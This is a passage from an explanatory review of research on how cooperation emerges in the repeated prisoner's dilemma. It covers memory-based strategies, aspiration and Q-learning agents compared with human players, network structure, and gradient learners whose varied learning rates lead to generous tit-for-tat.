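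Copying within a pair favours whoever earns more than their partner, as in the earlier population of two. Against someone who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns −c/2 per round while the defector earns b/2, so the win-stay, lose-shift player soon copies the defector. Copying between pairs favours players who do well together, so defectors in other pairs copy win-stay, lose-shift. With both kinds of copying, neither strategy takes over.

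To win at both levels, players must cooperate with their own kind despite occasional mistakes and never earn less than their partner. Murase and Baek call such strategies "friendly rivals." Tit-for-tat players can't recover from mistakes with each other, and win-stay, lose-shift players fall behind defectors. Friendly rivals need at least two rounds of memory. They make up only about one in 8,000 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory and one in 2.6 million with three, but once a player found one, it spread through the pairs.

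Friendly rival strategies lasted best when new strategies appeared fairly often compared with copying between pairs. Otherwise, players could drift to other cooperative strategies that defectors could exploit. Murase and Baek report similar results with two rounds of memory, so remembering a third round adds little once players can use a friendly rival strategy.

### How valuable must cooperation be?

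Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, derive a formula that separates the effect of memory from that of the network. Players interact with their neighbours and usually copy one of them, favouring those with higher payoffs. New strategies are rare. The average cooperation rate exceeds one half if b/c is above

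(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

The number τ describes the network. If τ is above 1, it is the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to evolve when players interact for a single round. The number L describes the repeated game, including which strategies players can use, how long games last and how often players err. When L is above 1, a smaller value means cooperation evolves more easily. In long games without mistakes, L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for deterministic memory-one strategies.

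On a network with τ = 10, reactive players therefore need a ratio of (50 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 3.4. A well-mixed population of N players has τ = −(N − 1), so the formula also covers 100 players who can all meet each other:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio needed | Network with τ = 10 | Well-mixed population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10 | no ratio is enough |
| Reactive strategies | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Memory-one strategies | 1.9 | 2.3 |

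As a well-mixed population grows, the required ratio approaches L. L falls further as players remember more rounds, if games are long and players make no mistakes. L also falls with more memory when players respond only to the other player's moves, though these players always need a higher ratio than those who remember both sides' moves.

Shorter memories work better in short games because most pairs stop playing before a long memory fills up. Reactive strategies can then lead to more cooperation than memory-one strategies. Frequent mistakes also favour reactive strategies. For deterministic memory-one players, L becomes negative when mistakes are common, which means cooperation is harder in the repeated game than in a single round.

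Deterministic reactive players are an exception, because even a tiny error rate makes L infinite, so repetition doesn't help. Of the four strategies, tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat don't move the average away from one half, because two players using either one cooperate half the time if they sometimes err. The result therefore depends on whether always cooperate does better than always defect. Tit-for-tat players reward the cooperator, but anti-tit-for-tat players reward the defector equally, so the two effects cancel out.

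All these thresholds assume weak selection, where payoffs hardly influence whom players copy. Sun and colleagues checked them in simulations with a selection strength of 0.005. With selection this weak, cooperation stays near one half on both sides of the threshold. In the example, a ratio above 1.9 therefore makes cooperation slightly more common than defection, but it doesn't mean that most players will cooperate under strong selection.

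### When one round is enough

In 2026, Nowak showed that players with one round of memory can cooperate almost fully even when the benefit barely exceeds the cost. Players copied each other by pairwise comparison, using their payoffs from only about two long games each. They reached the highest possible average payoff in every type of prisoner's dilemma tested, under these conditions:

- The population has at least 1,000 players.
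- Around 1% of revisions are random choices of a new strategy.
- New strategies often contain probabilities close to 0 or 1.
- Selection is fairly strong, but not so strong that players almost never copy someone who earns less.
- Players rarely make mistakes.

In donation games, cooperation remained high at costs of up to 99.7% of the benefit. Population size had a large effect, and a longer memory did not make up for a small population. At a cost of about 95% of the benefit, players with two rounds of memory reached 54% of the maximum payoff in a population of 100, 97% in a population of 1,000 and 99% in a population of 10,000.

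As in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, frequent exploration shortens periods of defection by introducing reciprocators. In a large population, it also keeps many cooperative strategies in use at once, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, more exploration instead shortened periods of cooperation.

Remembering two rounds instead of one helped in two cases. In prisoner's dilemmas where players couldn't randomise, those who remembered one round did poorly, while those who remembered two reached the maximum payoff. The second case was snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and a pair often earns the most by taking turns to cooperate. Players who remembered one round often got stuck with one cooperating for a long time while the other defected, whereas those who remembered two learned to alternate efficiently.

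These results depend on how players find new strategies. Nowak's populations did much worse with unbiased random exploration. The number of possible strategies grows so quickly with memory that random search may never find the best ones, though a more directed search might. Zheng and colleagues describe a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which Su and others discovered using multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learners adapt to each other by trial and error. The strategy did better than most known strategies in pairwise games, then spread in evolving populations and increased cooperation. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson, because a memory-one player could match its payoff against any one fixed memory-one opponent, but not necessarily against all of them with the same strategy.

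In prisoner's dilemmas, a longer memory helps most when something else hinders cooperation, such as rivalry within small groups or an inability to randomise. It adds little in large populations that explore often, or where win-stay, lose-shift already works well. It can do harm when games are short, when mistakes are frequent, or when a player has so many possible strategies that an opponent with fewer options finds a profitable strategy sooner.

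## Can players who learn by trial and error reach cooperation?

Players who learn by trial and error become more or less likely to repeat an action depending on the payoff they received for it. They don't copy anyone or calculate what another strategy would have earned. Two such players can settle into lasting cooperation, but it often takes a very long time, and small changes to the learning rule can lead them to defect instead.

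### Settling for a payoff that is good enough

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed one of the earliest models of this kind of learning in the 1950s. In the version common in work on social dilemmas, a player has a probability of cooperating and a target payoff A, the aspiration level. After each round, the player turns the payoff into a signal:

s = (payoff − A)/(largest possible gap between a payoff and A).

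If s is positive, the probability x that the player repeats the action they just took rises to x + ls(1 − x). If s is negative, it falls to x + lsx. The number l, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that A = 1 and l = 0.5:

| Outcome | Payoff | Signal s | Effect on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | Probability of cooperating moves a quarter of the way to 1 |
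| Only the partner cooperates | 3 | 1 | Probability of defecting moves halfway to 1 |
| Only the player cooperates | −1 | −1 | Probability of cooperating halves |
| Both defect | 0 | −0.5 | Probability of defecting falls by a quarter |

Two players who start out certain to defect are both dissatisfied with the result, so they become less likely to defect again. After two rounds, each defects with a probability of 56%, which leaves a 19% chance that both cooperate in the next round. If they do, both are satisfied and become more likely to cooperate again. If each player starts with a 50% chance of cooperating, ten rounds of mutual cooperation raise it to 97%, and the chance that they then cooperate forever is about 80%. If the run does end, their choices keep changing until another run begins. They can't settle on any other outcome, because no other outcome satisfies both.

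Neither player reciprocates on purpose or knows that the other exists. Their cooperation is fragile. If one player defects by accident after a long run of cooperation, that player earns 3, their partner earns −1, and each player's probability of cooperating returns to 50%.

The target, A, also has to be at the right level. If A is above 2, mutual cooperation disappoints both players and can't last. If A is below 0, mutual defection satisfies them and they may get stuck there. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, note that cooperation between aspiration learners depends on this level and on how it changes over time. A target that follows recent payoffs could drop to 0 during a long spell of defection, leaving the players no reason to try anything else. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration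 level* (2010) lists earlier studies in which reinforcement learners generally failed to cooperate in social dilemmas.

### A table of values

A Q-learner keeps a table instead of a single probability. Each row is a state, a situation the player can recognise, and each column is an action. Each entry, Q, estimates the total payoff the player will earn from now on by taking that action in that state, with each further round's payoff counting γ times as much as the one before. The player usually picks the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε explores by choosing at random.

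Suppose the state is the last round's pair of moves and the partner plays win-stay, lose-shift. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a player who had learned perfectly would have this table:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 20 | 19.2 |
| Only the partner defected | 15.2 | 18 |
| Only the player defected | 15.2 | 18 |
| Both defected | 20 | 19.2 |

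The 20 in the top row is 2/(1 − 0.9), the value of earning 2 in every round. Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes the action with the higher value in each row, so a player who faces this strategy learns to use it too.

Now suppose the player is still learning and values defection after mutual cooperation at 21, which is too high. They defect, the partner cooperates, and the player earns 3. The new state is "only the player defected", where the best value is 18. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the update is

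new Q = 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 18) = 18.9 + 1.92 = 20.82.

The player has just received the highest payoff in the game, but their estimate of the value of defecting goes down because the next state is worth less than they expected. After eight such updates, the estimate drops below 20, and the player starts to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

The discount factor γ affects this calculation in the same way as the continuation probability, since a player may care less about a later round because it is far off or because it may never happen. If γ were below one half, defecting after mutual cooperation really would be worth more than cooperating.

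### What the learner can see

A Q-learner with no state has only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. This player can't reciprocate, because they can't treat a partner who has just cooperated differently from one who has just defected. A player who sees only the partner's last move has a table with two rows and can learn tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift also requires the player's own last move. Early studies often used only the player's own last move as the state. Zheng and colleagues point out that this gives the player too little information about their surroundings.

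Players without a state can still cooperate for a while. In *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Di, Guan and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 players who each tracked only their running average payoffs from cooperating and from defecting. When most players defect, defection earns so little that its average drops below that of cooperation. Many players then switch to cooperating at about the same time, so they earn high payoffs from it. Later they rediscover that defecting earns more, and cooperation collapses again.

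These swings occurred only when each player met enough opponents per round. With few opponents, a player's payoff depended mostly on whom they met, so the players didn't switch together, and almost everyone defected. Cooperation arose when players switched at the same time, and none of them learned a strategy that would protect it.

### When two Q-learners cooperate

Zheng and colleagues describe a study of two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma where the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. The outcome depended on the learning rate and the discount factor:

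- With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, players cooperated at a high level, using win-stay, lose-shift.
- With a low learning rate and a low discount factor, there was some cooperation.
- In the remaining region, they defected.

Near the edges of the region of high cooperation, one player could earn much more than the other.

The table above helps to explain why a high learning rate harms cooperation. Suppose two players are cooperating and the partner defects once while exploring. The player earns −1 and moves to a state worth 18, so the update moves the value of cooperating from 20 towards −1 + 0.9 × 18 = 15.2. With α = 0.1, the value falls to 19.52, which is still above the 19.2 for defecting, so the player still prefers to cooperate. With α = 0.5, it falls to 17.6, and the player learns from a single unlucky round to defect after mutual cooperation. In this example, any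 learning rate above one sixth has this effect.

Barfuss and Meylahn studied a close relative of Q-learning in which players also see the last round's moves. When exploration is rare, only three pairs of strategies are stable:

- Both players always defect.
- Both play grim trigger, which here means cooperating only after both cooperated.
- Both play win-stay, lose-shift.

Tit-for-tat is not on the list because a patient player facing it learns not to retaliate. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, a player who forgives the defection restores cooperation immediately, while one who retaliates starts a long series of alternating defections.

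Grim trigger does not keep players cooperating for long if they explore. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, one of two cooperating players defects about once in 100 rounds. They recover only when both cooperate by chance in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds, so in the long run they both cooperate in only about 0.25% of rounds. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover within two rounds, as long as neither makes another mistake.

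For win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, players must care about the future and not explore too much. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition that Barfuss and Meylahn derive becomes

γ > 0.5/(1 − ε)².

When players explore in 10% of rounds, the discount factor γ must be above 0.62 for cooperation to be stable. When they explore in more than about 29% of rounds, no discount factor is high enough. Always defect is stable at any discount factor and exploration rate.

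### How luck helps learners out of defection

Players may never find a strategy, even if it is stable. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from learning by having players update their values with exact average payoffs instead of the payoffs they happened to get. From random starting values, at most 40–50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both low. When players with exact information switched straight to the best reply each time, at most 1.6% of pairs reached it.

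The next test reintroduced luck. Players kept their strategies fixed for 2,048 or 4,096 rounds and updated their values from what had actually happened. More than 80% of 1,000 pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift, about twice as many as before.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands random fluctuations better than always defect and grim trigger do. If so, a run of unusual payoffs can move a pair out of mutual defection more easily than out of cooperation. The simulations fit this explanation because the shares of always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. But the explanation is still a hypothesis, and there is no mathematical theory of these fluctuations yet.

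The opposite happened to copiers who saw only one payoff, because luck made defectors look successful and reduced cooperation. A defector's lucky payoff can lead a copier to defect too, whereas a Q-learner's luck changes only their own estimates. Later rounds can correct any bad strategy that results.

### Q-learners and people in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much pairs of Q-learners and pairs of people cooperated in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, players received 25 each for mutual defection, while a defector who met a cooperator received 50 and the cooperator received 12. The versions differed in the payoff for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48 each) and the continuation probability (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). The human data came from earlier experiments and from new sessions with 240 participants.

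For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners who saw the last round's moves. The learners explored less and less over time, and training stopped once neither had changed strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over the next 1,000 rounds. When mutual cooperation paid 40, the cooperation rates were:

| Continuation probability | People | Q-learners, standard exploration | Q-learners, extensive exploration |
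|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 85% |

People cooperated more than Q-learners with standard exploration in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Extensive exploration increased the Q-learners' cooperation only where cooperation was already attractive. It reduced their cooperation rate from 38% to 8% when the payoff for mutual cooperation was only 32 and the continuation probability was 0.95.

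Cooperation varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. At a continuation probability of 0.95, most pairs cooperated almost always or almost never, and the 55% in the table is the average across all pairs.

People and Q-learners also cooperated in different ways. Where cooperation was most attractive, 83% to 95% of people used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a variant of one of these. Q-learners often used win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. The latter cooperates only after both players defected. When both players use it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When mutual cooperation paid 48, the strategy was so common that raising the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced cooperation from 66% to 60%.

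This strategy can arise when both players have been defecting for a while and their estimates of the payoff from defecting fall. If both try cooperating at about the same time, both do well and keep doing it. Either could exploit the other, but they may stop exploring before they learn this. When Kasberger and colleagues made the players explore in at least 5% of rounds throughout, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

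A longer memory increased cooperation only among players who explored extensively. With a payoff of 40 and a continuation probability of 0.95, remembering three rounds instead of one reduced cooperation from 55% to 41% under standard exploration. Under extensive exploration, remembering two rounds raised it from 85% to 97%.

The comparison is not quite fair to either side. People switched partners after every game, and their results include games in which they were still learning, while the Q-learners kept the same partner and had finished learning. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the Q-learners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the 12 versions. Grim trigger became the Q-learners' main cooperative strategy, and win-shift, lose-shift disappeared. A harder task for the algorithms therefore does not explain the gap between people and Q-learners, but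 the strategies the Q-learners learn depend heavily on whether they keep the same partner.

### Learning among neighbours

On a lattice, players who copy their neighbours can sustain cooperation by forming clusters. Q-learners don't look at their neighbours' payoffs, so they need another way to sustain it.

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a lattice and varied the number of neighbours from one to 12. Each player chose one action for all neighbours, and the state was the number of neighbours who had cooperated. The benefit of cooperation was 11 times its cost. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours, but even then players cooperated in less than a third of rounds, alternating between about six rounds of cooperation and about 15 of defection.

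Ku and colleagues attribute the decline beyond three neighbours to too much information. A player with 12 neighbours has 13 states to learn about and rarely sees the ones in which many neighbours cooperate. These players kept switching and seldom cooperated two rounds in a row. However, players with more neighbours also respond less to any one neighbour's move. A cooperator then has less influence on whether others cooperate, which could reduce cooperation even if players had no trouble learning. The simulations don't separate the two explanations.

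With one neighbour, players cooperated only when exploring, although pairs of Q-learners can cooperate at a high level. One likely reason is that each player's neighbour was drawn at random from the four nearest players, so that neighbour was usually responding to someone else. But cooperation also peaked at a moderate number of neighbours, four, in a network where all ties ran both ways. The best-connected players in this network almost always defected, whereas such players usually cooperate and help sustain cooperation when players learn by copying others.

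In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied 32 learners who played one randomly chosen neighbour at a time. Each learner used a neural network instead of a table and saw its opponent's last move. In random networks with more than a fifth of all possible ties, most runs ended with every player defecting. Players with many neighbours rarely meet the same one twice in a row, so a player who defects against one neighbour is often punished by a different one or not at all. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that lasting ties help copiers cooperate.

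Son and colleagues also rewired networks without changing the average number of neighbours. Defection increased as the paths between players became shorter, which they attribute to defection spreading faster. But rewiring also breaks up overlapping neighbourhoods, so path length may not be the only cause.

Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies* that cooperation among Q-learners stayed fairly stable across many types of network. The later results show that this does not hold for every kind of Q-learner.

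### Knowing who the opponent is

Being able to recognise opponents can make players cooperate less. Son and colleagues let players choose their partners and, in some runs, told them who each opponent was. When players saw only the opponent's last move, knowing the opponent's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50%, and the difference from runs without identities was no longer statistically clear.

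Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each player has to learn. A defector needs to find only one victim and learn to exploit them. Cooperators are popular partners, so they meet many defectors and must learn to retaliate against each one separately. A longer record of moves lets cooperators recognise defectors by their behaviour and apply what they learned from one to the next.

In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) likewise let players on a lattice choose which neighbours to play. The players learned to avoid defectors, formed clusters of cooperators, and cooperated more than a comparison population of copiers. But their learning signal also included the average payoff that the opposite action earned across the population, so they did not learn entirely alone, and part of their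 advantage may come from knowing how others fared.

Zheng and colleagues describe a comparison that comes closer to isolating the learning rule. Players on a lattice played a public goods game and either copied neighbours using the Fermi function or used Q-learning. Q-learners began to cooperate at a substantially smaller multiplier than copiers did. The two groups also differed in what they knew, because Q-learners saw whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them, while copiers compared payoffs.

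### Do the results depend on tuned settings and endless training?

In many of these simulations, players cooperate only when the settings are carefully chosen. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports cooperation in the public goods game on a lattice only when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high. Ku and colleagues found almost no cooperation when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower.

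A high discount factor is the most consistent requirement for cooperation, but raising it further does not always help. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where players also respond to reputation, cooperation rises with the discount factor. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), which also includes reputation, cooperation peaks at an intermediate value, because at higher values distant payoffs outweigh the immediate benefit of a good reputation.

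The advice to learn slowly is less reliable. Ku and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduced cooperation among players with few neighbours but increased cooperation among players with many neighbours, who had too little experience of each state. In the games where cooperation was most attractive, Kasberger and colleagues found that about 70% of players always defected at the lowest learning rate, 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Their players gradually stopped exploring, so the slowest learners may have stopped before they had learned enough. Kasberger and colleagues found no settings that made Q-learners cooperate more than people in every version of the game.

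The amount of training is harder to defend if the learners are meant to represent people or animals. The players that Barfuss and Meylahn simulated needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation when they updated after every round, and about 100,000 when they updated in batches. At one round a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. Software that trades or sets prices can play that many rounds, but the other side and the market would have to stay much the same in the meantime.

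Learners can also look less cooperative than they would become with longer training. In an influential 1996 study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites, pairs of Q-learners rarely cooperated. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the study used too few rounds and too little exploration. People in the laboratory start cooperating after only a few games. Kasberger and colleagues attribute this partly to people's lifetime of practice and their ability to guess what a partner intends.

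## What happens when self-interested learners adapt to a whole population?

The Q-learners in the last section learned by trial and error which actions gave higher payoffs. Suppose instead that players always know which small change to their strategy would raise their own payoff fastest, and make that change. Pairs of such players usually end up defecting. In a large population, the same selfish learning can lead nearly everyone to cooperate, but this depends on whom players learn from at each step and on whether they all learn at the same speed.

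### When it pays to cooperate more

This way of learning is called gradient ascent. After each long game, a player with the reactive strategy (p, q) does the following:

1. Work out how much their payoff would change with a tiny increase in p, and with a tiny increase in q. These two numbers are the gradient.
2. Multiply both numbers by a learning rate η and add the results to p and q.
3. If either probability has left the permitted range, move it back to the nearest limit.

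Here the learning rate sets only the size of the step. It says nothing about how much the player remembers.

The equations from the first section show which way the player will move. Player 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round, and player 2 cooperates at the rate x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Substituting the second into the first gives

player 1's payoff = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 controls only x₁, their own rate of cooperation. Each extra unit of x₁ lowers their payoff by c but makes the partner cooperate r₂ more, which adds br₂. Player 1 therefore gains by cooperating more only if r₂ is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, so player 1 in the first section gained by cooperating more with a partner whose degree of reciprocity was 0.6.

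Raising either p or q makes a player cooperate more, so against any one partner both should rise or both should fall. They don't move equally fast, though. A player uses p only after the partner cooperates and q only after the partner defects. The formulas that Wolfe and Plotkin derive can be written as

gain from raising p = (br₂ − c)x₂/(1 − r₁r₂)

gain from raising q = (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂).

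If the partner almost always defects, x₂ is close to zero, so the player's q changes quickly and their p hardly changes. When both players reciprocate strongly, one extra act of cooperation leads to many more, and the division by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for this.

### Why fixed pairs usually end in defection

Suppose a strong reciprocator always plays the same, less responsive partner, with b = 3, c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Their first step looks like this:

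| | Strategy | Degree of reciprocity | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | −0.007 | −0.041 |
| Player 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 | +0.036 | +0.131 |

Player 2 faces a reciprocator and learns to cooperate more. But player 1 still defects most of the time, so player 2 mainly raises q, which lowers player 2's degree of reciprocity from 0.2 to about 0.1. Player 1 now has even less reason to cooperate. If the pair keeps learning, player 1 exploits player 2 until player 1 hardly reciprocates at all. Player 2 then stops cooperating, the roles reverse for a while, and both end up defecting.

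Each player takes the other's strategy as given and ignores how their own behaviour affects what the other will learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that ordinary trained agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while agents that took account of their opponent's next update rediscovered tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing the other player's learning rule.

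Some pairs keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players start out cooperating fully and have no reason to change, but two unconditional cooperators, who also start out cooperating fully, soon learn to defect. Such cooperation is rare when starting strategies are random. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs, with a little noise in each update. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs cooperated less than 5% of the time, and the other 1.1% cooperated almost fully.

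### A new partner at every step

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 players who kept changing partners. The players used memory-one strategies in the same prisoner's dilemma that Cohen and colleagues used, which pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After each long game, both partners took one small gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.001.

In permanent pairs, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1. When the program instead paired everyone at random before each game, the average payoff first fell, then rose to 3, the level at which everyone cooperates, even though no learner had become less selfish.

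The way strategies changed helps explain this. At first, most partners reciprocate too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so most players learn to defect, but a few strategies close to tit-for-tat survive. A defector permanently paired with another defector would never meet one of these reciprocators, but in a mixed population everyone meets them now and then, and each meeting makes cooperation a little more attractive. As more players reciprocate, these meetings become more common. Players then also become more forgiving, up to a point.

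The result depends on several conditions:

- **Large groups.** When McAvoy and colleagues divided the 1,000 players into isolated groups, groups only a little larger than two did not reliably reach the best payoff. They found no simple rule for how large a group must be.
- **Random partners.** McAvoy and colleagues speak of flexibility in partner choice, but their players can't seek out cooperators or avoid defectors. They simply get a new partner at random.
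- **Varied starting strategies.** If everyone starts by always defecting, no amount of mixing will change that.
- **Long games.** A game lasted 10,000 rounds on average, and whether much shorter games would do is an open question.
- **Suitable payoffs.** In a prisoner's dilemma that paid 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited, neither permanent pairs nor mixed populations reliably did well. Here a player who exploits half the time and is exploited half the time averages 2.5, less than two defectors get. This can't happen in a donation game, where the same average is (b − c)/2 and defectors get 0.

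Mixing partners can also do harm in other games. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, so one has to give way. Permanent pairs soon settled who would give way, while players with changing partners had trouble agreeing.

In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, cooperation among copiers survived when they kept the same partners but collapsed when they changed partners. Gradient learners show the opposite pattern. Their games are far longer, so reciprocity has time to work within a single meeting, and they don't abandon it just because a partner earned more. But when Kasberger and colleagues rematched Q-learners, who also learn alone, within groups of ten, cooperation mostly disappeared. The groups may have been too small, or Q-learners may respond differently to changing partners.

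### Equal and unequal learning rates

In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin published a model in which all 2,500 players play everyone, themselves included, in each step, rather than meeting by chance. Each player calculates the gradient of their average payoff over these games, and then everyone updates at once. The players use reactive strategies, drawn at random at the start, and the cost of cooperation is half its benefit. Both p and q must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, as if players made a mistake in one move in a thousand.

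Wolfe and Plotkin compared two populations with the same average learning rate. In one, every player had a rate of 0.2. In the other, each player had a fixed rate drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39. The equal-rate population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero, while the varied-rate population reached generous tit-for-tat, with p at its maximum and q mostly near one half, and earned almost as much as unconditional cooperators would.

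### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

Players in both populations become less forgiving at first. Only about one in eight of the random starting strategies has a degree of reciprocity above one half, the threshold at these payoffs. Averaged over all partners, the gradient therefore points toward lower p and q for every player. In the first step, a fast learner at (0.95, 0.5) with a rate of 0.39 lowers each by at least 0.06, while a slow learner at the same point with a rate of 0.01 lowers each by a 39th as much.

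By the time the slow learner has moved far, most of the fast learners are defecting, which changes the direction in which it moves. Against partners who always defect apart from rare mistakes, q falls 999 times as fast as p. At a rate of 0.01, q takes about 100 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0, while p falls by only 0.0005. The slow learner therefore stops forgiving defection but still answers cooperation with cooperation.

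Eventually everyone in both populations has the lowest possible q, and only p can still change. At this point, the population with equal rates has the higher average p. The population with varied rates has more players who always defect, but it also has a few with a higher p than anyone in the other population, and these few determine what happens next.

A small number of strong reciprocators can be enough because they have much to gain from each other. For a player with a degree of reciprocity of 0.95, one partner like themselves is as strong a reason to raise p as about 180 defectors are to lower it. For a player who always defects, that same partner outweighs fewer than two defectors. The strongest reciprocators therefore start to cooperate more while the defectors around them do not change. As the reciprocators' p rises, everyone else has more reason to cooperate.

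Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether the variation matters only in the first stage. They took the population with varied rates at the point where forgiveness had disappeared and gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate, and the population still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they gave the other population varied rates at the same point, it still ended in defection. Varied rates therefore had their effect by preserving reciprocity while forgiveness collapsed.

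Once enough players reciprocate strongly, forgiveness benefits players again. Without it, an occasional mistake leads to a run of defections, and a player gains by ending the run if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above one half. By step 5,800, everyone had the highest possible p, and q averaged 0.41.

Generosity then stops growing near 1 − c/b, the limit derived earlier for copiers who know average payoffs in very long games. Above this limit, players forgive so much that their degree of reciprocity drops below c/b, and others gain by defecting against them. In the simulation, a few players began to do this, but the rest became less forgiving in response, and nearly all of the exploiters stopped defecting. At exactly 1 − c/b, a player's partners earn the same whatever they do, so no one has a reason to change.

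### What is proved and what is simulated

The central finding, that varied rates lead from random strategies to generous tit-for-tat, comes from simulations. Wolfe and Plotkin prove several results about parts of the process:

- Once nobody forgives, a condition on how reciprocity is distributed guarantees that everyone will end up always defecting, whatever their learning rates.
- A second condition guarantees that everyone will reach tit-for-tat, but only if q can't rise again. In the full model it does rise.
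- Among populations in which everyone has the highest possible p, generous tit-for-tat is the only one where no player gains by changing q.
- If players with equal rates all move from generous tit-for-tat to the same strategy with a degree of reciprocity below c/b, they can never return, provided that their steps are not too large.

Neither simulated population met the first two conditions when its forgiveness reached zero. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900 and was then certain to end in defection. In the population with varied rates, forgiveness began to rise again before the condition for tit-for-tat was met, so no theorem covers its path to cooperation.

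Cooperation was fragile in simulations where everyone learned at the same rate. With 250 players, raising everyone's q by one millionth led the population with equal learning rates to defection, while the population with varied rates recovered. Wolfe and Plotkin also ran 500 simulations for each kind of population in which they changed the strategies of a random fraction of players by small random amounts. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did.

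The last stage is also very slow. After 25,000 steps, one player was still exploiting the others. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 players for ten billion more steps, at 100 times the original learning rates. The players came very close to generous tit-for-tat but did not reach it.

### Is variation necessary?

In further simulations, cooperation emerged with 10, 100 and 1,000 players and at different costs. It became more common as its benefit grew, and greater variation in learning rates allowed it at lower benefits, though at some benefit-to-cost ratios no amount of variation was enough. With 1,000 players, a given combination of settings almost always produced the same outcome, but with 10 the outcome often depended on chance.

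A population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update. Isolated pairs with noise mostly defected, as described above, so noise seems to help only in a larger population.

The players that McAvoy and colleagues simulated also had equal learning rates, and they cooperated. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this to brief encounters, but chance can't be the whole explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues got nearly the same result from an equation for an infinitely large population, in which luck averages out. The timing of updates may also matter. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, players update after each meeting, so someone who already defects as much as possible can't become less cooperative after meeting another defector, but can become more cooperative after meeting a reciprocator. Players in the newer model average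 over all partners before updating, so the many defectors can cancel out the influence of the few reciprocators. The models also differ in their payoffs and starting strategies, and nobody has yet changed these features one at a time.

Evidence from other kinds of learning is mixed on whether varied learning rates help cooperation. On networks where players copy each other, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, found that cooperation does better if players with many connections update less often. The benefit there comes from matching players' speed to their position, not from variation itself. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies a fixed pair of learners based on a theory of how brains predict and act, and finds that they were generally more likely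 to cooperate when their learning rates were similar. This doesn't contradict the result for populations, because a pair has no large stock of strategies for slow learners to preserve, but it is a reason not to expect varied rates to help everywhere.

### The same strategies under copying

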